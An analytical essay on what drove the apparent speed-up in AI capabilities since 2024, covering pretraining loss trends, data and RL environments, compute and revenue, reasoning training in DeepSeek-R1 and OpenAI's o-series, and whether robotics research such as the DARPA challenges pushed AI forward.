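Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. This is the best available evidence against the simple compute account, because OpenAI's models began improving faster on benchmarks while its pretraining was hardly improving.

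The new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, which changed how text is split into tokens, could have hidden some improvement. If it divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. A model that still scored 0.91 would be about 10% better. Measuring the loss per byte of text would remove the problem, but Zvi raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for it. If it didn't, pretraining improved somewhat during the plateau, though this wouldn't explain why benchmark scores began rising faster.

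Reasoning training may have needed a model above a certain size, but OpenAI's account suggests that the missing research was at least as important. OpenAI says GPT-4 could already make productive use of written reasoning, and that this ability motivated the company to develop reasoning models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first reasoning models followed 18 months later. If this account is right, OpenAI had enough hardware well before it worked out the training. However, this is one company's recollection, and GPT-4 may have been good enough to suggest the method without being good enough for the method to work well.

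### The fall in loss since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's losses. The first falls by about 0.022 a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, but the first line covers a plateau. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, more than the first line falls in three years. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, and the recent rate is less than four times that.

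OpenAI attributes the faster pace mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though it reports that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research using compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time progress sped up as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, some of the recent pace is catch-up and won't last.

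These losses can't be reliably converted into effective compute, because nobody knows how low the loss on OpenAI's code could go. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the loss above that minimum, as the Chinchilla formula implies for ordinary text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 19 times the effective compute if the minimum is 0.5, about 70 times if it is 0.6, and more than 3,000 times if it is 0.7. We therefore can't tell from a steeper line on the loss chart how much faster the inputs grew, or how much came from chips and how much from methods.

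The chart's measurements may be less reliable than they appear. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is an artefact and that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small. Zvi doubts that it is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Comparisons between companies are mostly impossible because each tests on different text. Microsoft, however, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve, which also falls over time. A commenter on Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, observed that the curve shows Anthropic built Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on the same pretrained model. If so, any difference in ability between the two came from later training.

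### Data as a separate input

If efficiency improves 10x a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. A gain that large would be hard to attribute to algorithms alone, and Epoch AI points out that the two designs don't look that different. Some of the unexplained gain may come from methods that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Much of the rest probably comes from data.

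In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, datasets accounted for about two-thirds of the efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. The pair scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, which depends partly on how closely the training data resemble that text. If the gains from data and model design multiply, they come to 44x in six years, or about 1.9x a year. The experiments used public datasets and left out RL, so data that companies buy or make could explain some of the gap with the higher estimates.

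AI companies now buy practice tasks for their models as well as text. Each task comes in an RL environment, which also includes the software the model works in and a way to grade the result. An environment might contain a broken program, tools to repair it and tests the repair must pass. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including these environments, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

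Redwood Research argues that such purchases don't belong under algorithmic progress. A better algorithm consists of a few ideas that make all of a company's compute more productive. Hand-built environments are more like machinery, because a company can accumulate them for as long as it keeps paying. If AI systems generate the environments instead, the spending is mostly on compute. The same 10,000 practice tasks could therefore count as data, compute or algorithmic progress, depending on who made them and how.

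Data can also limit how much compute is worth using. In 2025, Redwood Research believed that a shortage of useful environments was holding back reinforcement learning. A company in that position gains little from more chips, because its model would only repeat the tasks it already has. New environments let the company use idle chips it already had, and the accounts then record more training compute.

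This makes better data a plausible cause of the 2024 speed-up, especially because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better data explains that year better than scale-dependent algorithms do. But no yearly series tracks the quality of companies' data, so nobody can check whether it began improving faster in 2024 or had been improving steadily for years.

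### Revenue and investment

Money affects models only through what it buys, so adding it to compute, data and research staff would count the same inputs twice. More spending may still be why those inputs grew faster.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026, according to Todd. He attributes the rising growth rate mainly to Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. The combined growth rate can rise even when each company's rate stays constant. For example, if one company grows 3.5x a year, another grows 10x, and the second starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, the total grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third.

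The timing also counts against revenue as the cause of the speed-up in 2024. Revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, after progress on the benchmarks had sped up, and data centres take time to build. Customers probably paid more because the models had improved. Investors could have supplied the money earlier, but the plateau in pretraining at OpenAI and the small models of 2024 don't suggest that extra chips produced the first gains. Revenue is more likely to have sustained the faster pace than to have started it, since it can pay for larger RL runs and more environments.

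More money doesn't always buy proportionally more compute. Todd reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years in which compute got about 30% cheaper each year. At the higher price, a company has to spend 2.6 times as much to double its compute. Manufacturing may become a firmer limit. In 2025, Redwood Research estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of chip factories' capacity. At that share, AI chip production can double fewer than three times before the industry has to build more factories or make better use of the ones it has.

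### How far behind developers with fewer chips are

If compute drives progress, developers with less of it should be behind, and how far behind they are gives a rough idea of how much compute matters. Chinese companies are the usual example because the United States restricts their access to the most advanced chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026).

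Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods. The expected delay in years is:

delay = log(10) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Assuming a tenfold gap, the delay is about 18 months if compute grows 4.5x a year and is the only source of progress. The delay falls to about 11 months if efficiency also grows 3x a year, and to about seven if efficiency grows 10x. Amodei's range fits the last two cases and would be hard to explain by compute alone. With a threefold gap, however, compute alone would produce a delay of about nine months, which also fits his range.

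The assumption of equal methods is no safer. Developers who are behind can read published research, hire experienced staff and train on the leading models' outputs, which shortens the delay without making compute less important to the leader. They may also rent chips abroad or concentrate on well-known benchmarks. But American companies sometimes keep their best models private for months, so comparing public models understates the gap. Amodei also had an interest in his estimate, which he gave while explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was substantial.

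## Comparisons between models: reasoning training and the change of 2024

The leading explanation of the 2024 acceleration is that AI companies found a new use for compute. Larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains when companies began reasoning training, which applies RL to problems with checkable answers and brought large gains at low cost. Models with this training also did better when they wrote more before answering, so companies could improve answers by using more compute on each question. Comparisons between models with and without reasoning training leave little doubt that it helped, but it is harder to show that it began early enough to have caused the acceleration.

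### One training step on a mathematics problem

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At each training step, its R1-Zero model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Suppose one problem asks for the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ ÷ 5, which is 1. The model picks each token partly at random, so its 16 attempts differ. Each attempt ends with a number in a box, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the number is right and 0 if it is wrong, without marking the working. A second reward, for laying out the answer correctly, works the same way.

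The program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the whole group:

advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program adjusts the model to make every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the adjustment small, one rule caps how much the update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and another penalises drift from a recent copy of the model.

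If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right 15.6% of the time on every problem would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 93% of them. With a success rate of 1%, that share falls to 15%, and with 0.1% it falls to under 2%. The method therefore becomes much less useful as the starting model gets weaker, though it has no exact cutoff.

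RL also gets little information from each answer. An attempt several thousand tokens long is marked only right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the model is corrected on every token.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its base model

DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of reasoning training on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote among 16 answers. Its size and pretraining data stayed the same, so they can't explain the gain. No other public comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training this well.

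The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The final score therefore reflects both better reasoning and more inference compute.

The base model's pretraining text also contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure helped the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Even so, the same RL might have achieved much less with a base model trained on the web as it was in 2020.

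R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1, its main release, in several stages. An early version trained on a few thousand readable examples scored 59.0% on the AIME, and RL raised this to 74.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model made from the same base. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives V3 133.1 points and R1 139.7. The 6.6-point gap is more than a year's progress at the non-reasoning models' average rate, though the two models were released 25 days apart.

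Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that V3 had already learned from the outputs of an early version of R1, so the gap between the two models, if anything, understates the effect of reasoning training. R1 improved much less on software engineering, where slow tests had kept DeepSeek from doing much RL. This is further evidence that RL caused the gains in mathematics.

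The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 was cheap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate of about $1 million, or a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model. DataFunTalk's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover* gives DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the base model. The lower figure fits the published training settings better. Under those settings, R1-Zero could have generated at most about 210 billion tokens during training, while the higher estimate assumes that R1's training took 2 trillion.

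### GPT-4.5 compared with o1 and o3

OpenAI tried both larger pretraining and reasoning training within a few months. The test scores in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), except those for o1, which come from Guo and colleagues. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning model? | AIME 2024 | GPQA | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
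| GPT-4o | No | 9.3% | 53.6% | 129.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36.7% | 71.4% | 137.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 79.2% | 75.7% | 142.7 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Yes | 87.3% | 79.7% | 141.5 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 8 points on the ECI after a much larger pretraining run. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by about 13 points, though Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, its likely base model. Reasoning training therefore raised the score far more per unit of extra training compute than the larger pretraining run did.

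But this wasn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI's o1 writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and GPT-4.5 doesn't, so o1 also used more inference compute relative to its size. Redwood Research suspects that GPT-4.5 got less benefit from RL than it could have, because RL is awkward to run on such a large model. A big pretraining run without reasoning training fell behind, but that doesn't mean pretraining had stopped helping, and OpenAI expected the two approaches to complement each other.

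GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on other tests. It answered 62.5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 15% for o3-mini, which is a small model. Reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned. GPT-4.5 also scored 32.6% on SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, compared with 10.8% for o3-mini.

Four months after o1, OpenAI released o3, which used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 147.1 on the ECI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain which base model o3 uses, but Redwood Research guesses that it is GPT-4.1, which came out two days before o3 and scored 137.5. If that is right, reasoning training and longer answers added almost 10 points.

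### How much comes from longer answers

To measure the improvement, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9x on GPQA. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

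Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps show how much of this gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. It found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would mean roughly 3x from each. The split is imprecise because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

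OpenAI's charts for o1 make RL look less effective than longer answers. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Across that range, longer answers raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. This comparison somewhat understates the value of RL, because RL taught the model to make good use of long answers. A company also pays for training only once, but pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question.

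Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare the two, but they were barely better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken.

### The acceleration seems to start too early

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, but most fits put the change of pace in the spring. Some non-reasoning models were also on the faster trend. Between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, the best non-reasoning score on the ECI rose by 6.7 points, or about 12 points a year, close to the reasoning models' 14. If non-reasoning models were improving this fast, something other than long written reasoning must have been helping them.

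One reply is that the date is imprecise, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in METR's series after o1-preview. The fitting method can also make the change look earlier than it was. A line with one bend can't jump, so if scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the line has to bend earlier to reach them.

Epoch AI's separate lines for the two kinds of model indicate roughly how large this effect could be. On the day of o1-preview's release, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models, and it rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A sudden jump in September could therefore produce a fitted bend in the spring or even the winter before. This weakens the objection considerably, but it doesn't explain why ordinary models improved so quickly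 that summer.

Another reply is that companies were already using RL on checkable problems, without the long reasoning. The usual suspected example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering when it came out in June 2024. Its October version came within 1.5 ECI points of o1-preview. But people infer this from the model's strengths, which could also have come from better programming data. The idea also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's finding that Anthropic's models as a group didn't improve faster in 2024.

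Reasoning models may also have improved ordinary ones, because a developer can train an ordinary model on a reasoning model's outputs. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 may have been trained this way, because its mathematics scores are high. Such training would make the ordinary models of late 2024 and early 2025 a poor guide to progress without reasoning training. It is less likely to explain the progress of models released in the spring of 2024.

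Defenders of the reasoning explanation also point out that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data well. However, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two groups overlap for less than six months. Dividing models by type is almost the same as dividing them by date, and any other improvement made in 2025 counts towards the reasoning line. The overlap supports a jump in late 2024, when reasoning models scored well above the others, but it is too short to show that reasoning training caused the steeper slope afterwards.

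A later pair of models suggests that the slope had other causes as well. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 235B model on the same day, one that writes out its thinking and one that answers directly. They scored 144.8 and 139.0, a slightly smaller gap than the one between R1 and V3 half a year earlier. If only reasoning models had sped up, the gap should have widened. Two pairs from two companies are weak evidence, but they suggest that some of the progress in 2025 helped both kinds of model.

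Reasoning training is therefore a good explanation for the jump in late 2024 and for part of the faster pace since. The rise during the previous spring and summer probably had another cause, such as better data or an earlier form of RL.

### Why RL compute can't keep growing so fast

RL compute could grow tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3 because it started so small. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. The table shows why this growth rate couldn't last, assuming that pretraining takes 100 units of compute and that RL grows tenfold at each step.

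| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09x |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to total training compute, while the third multiplies the total by 5.5. Once RL takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does, which Epoch AI puts at around 4x a year. Epoch AI expected RL to reach that point by about 2026. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model's RL had already used about as much compute as its pretraining.

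Scaling up RL compute could have a large effect on progress. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1 on the ECI after a tenfold increase in RL compute. A tenfold increase every four months would add about 13 points a year at that rate, close to the observed trend. If RL compute grew 4x a year, the same relationship would add fewer than 3 points. This rough calculation attributes all of o3's improvement to RL.

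### Whether the slowdown arrived

An early 2026 forecast based on METR's data used the same reasoning to predict that growth in time horizons would begin to slow in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months by 2027. The gain from the fast years would last, because two years of doubling every three and a half months produces horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. The forecaster also allowed that AI might instead become useful enough in research to speed progress up further.

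METR's time horizons can't show whether progress has slowed, because its tasks are too easy for the newest models. The ECI showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026. Its top score rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, compared with about 12 points in the year to December 2025. No model in Epoch AI's data, which end on 1 September, had beaten Claude Fable 5, but it had taken longer for a model to beat o1. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models had been improving faster also counts against a slowdown, though that may have a different cause. The forecast slowdown had not appeared by December 2026, but the forecast allowed another year for it.

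The arithmetic of RL compute could be right even though the forecast has so far looked wrong. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that companies had enough chips for about 30 times as much RL as o3 had used. If compute grew about fourfold by June 2026, RL could have grown roughly 120-fold. At 4.4 points for each tenfold increase, that would add about 9 points, but the top score rose by 15. The other 6 would need another source, such as better practice tasks, better training methods or the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining. RL compute may have contributed less than 9 points, since some of o3's gain over o1 probably came from a better base model.

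### An algorithmic change that depends on compute

Reasoning training is a method, so growth accounting counts its benefits as algorithmic progress. But it also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, both for the training and to generate the longer answers that result. The hardware and reasoning explanations are therefore compatible, though they differ on what was missing before 2024.

A lack of chips did not hold back the RL itself. Even the higher estimate for R1 is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the largest training runs of the time. Many companies could have done a training run that size years earlier. The base model didn't need record-breaking hardware either, since pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 3% of the largest runs.

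A defender of the hardware explanation can reasonably reply that a company starting in 2022 would have needed far more compute to build a base model as good as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek was working in late 2024, with better methods than earlier developers had and with web text that included the answers of larger models. The same argument probably applies to very small reasoning models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained with less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, according to Epoch AI, but it had first learned from the outputs of o3-mini.

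Compute is a stronger explanation for what happened after the first reasoning models. Many laboratories had enough compute to train R1, but not to scale up RL tenfold again and again or to serve long answers to millions of users. The companies that could do this had already bought large numbers of chips for pretraining and for serving their customers.

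## Field trials: whether robots in the real world pushed AI forward

Researchers worked out some of the techniques behind reasoning training by teaching simulated robots to walk. That is the most direct link between robotics and the recent speed-up. An older and much broader claim is that work on robots improves all of AI, because researchers can't simplify the physical world to suit their methods.

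### Brooks's case for robots

When researchers simplify a problem to make it manageable, they may do the hard part themselves. They have less chance to do this with a robot in an ordinary room, because its sensors are noisy and objects move while it is choosing what to do. Methods that work there should also cope with noise, surprises and time pressure elsewhere, so researchers working on robots would select better methods for AI in general.

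The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave this argument its best-known form in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he used the example of a program that plans how a person can use a chair to reach some bananas. Before the program starts, a researcher has to reduce the scene to symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS. Brooks thought the hard part was picking out what matters in the scene, which the researcher had already done.

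His alternative was to connect sensors to motors as directly as possible. He called the world its own best model, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses it often enough has little need for an internal description. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The parts of its software did not send messages to one another. A laser system steered the robot until it faced a can. The arm's controls detected that the wheels had stopped and began a search, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers. Herbert could therefore take a can from a person, although it had no program for doing so.

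Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. Moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, so he concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move and sense. He acknowledged another reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI could start from them, but replied that robots with symbolic software performed worse than his own. That comparison covers only robots, so it doesn't show that a program needs a body to prove theorems.

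Brooks's robots pose a bigger difficulty for the idea that work on robots selects the methods that matter for AI. In 1990 they favoured small, hand-built systems, but large neural networks later succeeded. His group connected the behaviours by hand, and he says in a footnote that the approach is completely unrelated to neural networks. Building behaviours automatically was still on his list of unsolved problems. The robots also needed hardly any computing power. Two of them, toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects, each ran on a chip with 256 logic gates.

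Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed that AI programs work in real software, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments need less money and expertise. The RL environments that AI companies now buy are close to what he proposed. A model in one of them has to deal with unexpected errors and the results of its own actions, but it doesn't need a body.

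### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was also evolutionary. Evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, so they feel easy to people, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized the paradox as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", a line that *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* repeats.

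The paradox fits badly with the idea that robotics drove AI forward, though people often cite it in support. If physical skills are the hardest for machines, robots should improve last, after the rest of AI. A supporter has to add that work on robots produces useful methods even while the robots still perform poorly.

The paradox may not be true. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers leave out both kinds because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks seem to show that what is easy for people is hard for machines. Object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning on GPUs suddenly improved results around 2012.

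Another explanation for the lag in robotics is a shortage of recorded data on physical skills. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that nobody posts instructions on the web for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it builds robot models and collects the data for them. But if the explanation is right, solving robotics needn't reveal anything new about intelligence in general.

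### The desert races

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the best-documented field trials. It offered prizes for driverless vehicles and later for disaster robots.

| Contest | Task | Started | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Mock city with traffic | 11 | 6 |
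| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks | 23 | 3 |

In the first DARPA Grand Challenge race, in 2004, the best vehicle travelled only 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014, *The DARPA Grand Challenge*). Five vehicles finished the second race 18 months later. Before both races, DARPA told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle the terrain, which suggested that the obstacle was software. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the second race in just under seven hours. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains what the car learned from data.

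Five lasers on the roof measured the ground ahead. The software marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts the measured height of a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, so the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team found that the error grew with the time between two measurements, so they raised the height threshold for measurements taken further apart in time.

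To tune the test, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labeled the strip the car had driven over as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings one at a time to match these labels. False obstacles fell to 0.002% of drivable ground, while the share of off-road ground marked as obstacles barely changed.

The lasers reached only about 22 metres, far enough for driving at 25 miles an hour. A camera covered up to 70 metres ahead. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found drivable, looked for the same colours further away, and let the car go faster if it found them. It kept relearning as the car moved, and adjusted in less than a second when the car went from pavement to grass. The software also learned from recordings of a human driver how much to slow down on rough ground and how quickly to speed up again.

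Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* says the winning car, Stanley, relied massively on machine learning. The learned parts were tiny by later standards, consisting of a few thresholds and a short list of colours, and the race software ran on three ordinary Pentium computers. Stanley would probably have finished without its camera, but the team estimates that it would have taken about 11 minutes longer and might have lost to a car from Carnegie Mellon University. Using a human driver to label the data wasn't new, and the team credits similar work from 1993.

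The race exposed problems that a more controlled test would have missed. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, for up to about a second, and the delays put phantom obstacles on its map. It swerved sharply four times as a result. But DARPA had simplified the task considerably. Two hours before the start, it gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 points, and when one vehicle caught up with another, officials stopped the slower one so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Stanley couldn't drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

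The Urban Challenge added moving traffic and California's driving rules, and Carnegie Mellon won. DARPA's *grand challenge* credits the desert races with helping to create the research community behind later driverless cars. That is plausible, since Thrun went on to lead the Google project that became Waymo. But the claim is only about cars, and DARPA admits that even the effects on driverless vehicles aren't easy to quantify. Neural networks took off in 2012 because of photographs and graphics cards, with no obvious contribution from the races.

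### Disaster robots and driverless taxis

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots had up to an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. The South Korean team KAIST won in about 44 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which spared it much of the difficulty of walking, while many of the other robots fell over.

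Most teams relied on engineered planning and balance instead of large learned models. By then, AlexNet was three years old and neural networks had become the standard method for image recognition. Robotics was behind in using powerful learning methods, when it should have been ahead if the physical world were the best place to discover them.

Driverless taxis have since moved from field trials to commercial service. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

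Waymo's paid rides across the United States grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to *Waymo* on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. The service is still small compared with Uber, whose 13.5 billion trips in 2025 come to about 260 million a week, more than 500 times as many.

The tenfold growth began at about the time the ECI started rising faster, but that is weak evidence of a connection. Waymo had been testing cars on public roads for about 15 years by then, and ride numbers depend on permits, vehicles and the number of cities served as well as on software. In at least one case, work on language models also contributed to work on cars. In October 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving system they had built on Google's language model Gemini.

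### From simulated walking to language models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data. A simulated robot tries some movements and receives a reward for moving forward, and a program adjusts the robot's neural network. If one adjustment is too large, the robot may start to fall on every attempt, and nearly all its new data will then be about falling.

John Schulman and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour. They tested it on simulated robots that swam, hopped and walked, and on Atari video games. The calculations were complicated, so in 2017 Schulman and others at OpenAI introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each action, PPO tries to increase this quantity:

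min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

*A* is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The ratio *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function replaces anything above 1.2 with 1.2 and anything below 0.8 with 0.8. Suppose the robot had a 10% chance of taking a step that worked well. The quantity grows only until that chance reaches 12%, so the update gains nothing by raising it further. If the step worked badly, the update gains nothing by lowering the chance below 8%.

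Language models have the same weakness as walking robots, because a bad update can make a model write nonsense and then learn from it. OpenAI used PPO to train GPT-2 on human ratings in 2019 and used it again for ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek's method for R1 is a variant of PPO that compares answers within a group, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

Researchers also used simulated robots to develop training on human ratings. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, with TRPO used to update its policy. OpenAI later trained language models in much the same way, with people comparing pieces of text.

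This is the best evidence for the robotics explanation, but the robots were simulated, so a computer could restart them after every fall and give each attempt an exact reward. Brooks distrusted such simplified worlds. The success of these simulations suggests that the problem of controlling a body helped AI progress, even without the complications of a physical one.

The other weakness is that RL for language models would probably have arrived without simulated robots, though it might have come later or worked less reliably at first. Atari games pose the same problem of unstable updates, and the PPO experiments included 49 of them. The underlying idea of making rewarded actions more likely goes back at least to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) found that simpler, REINFORCE-style methods trained language models on human ratings at least as well as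 PPO.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

Methods have mostly moved from the rest of AI into robotics. Researchers developed modern image recognition on labelled photographs and the transformer on translated text, and roboticists adopted both. Robots still need their own data, though. Physical Intelligence's robot model succeeded 52% of the time on a set of household tasks after training on some practice data for each. An ordinary vision-language model with the same practice data but no earlier robot training never succeeded.

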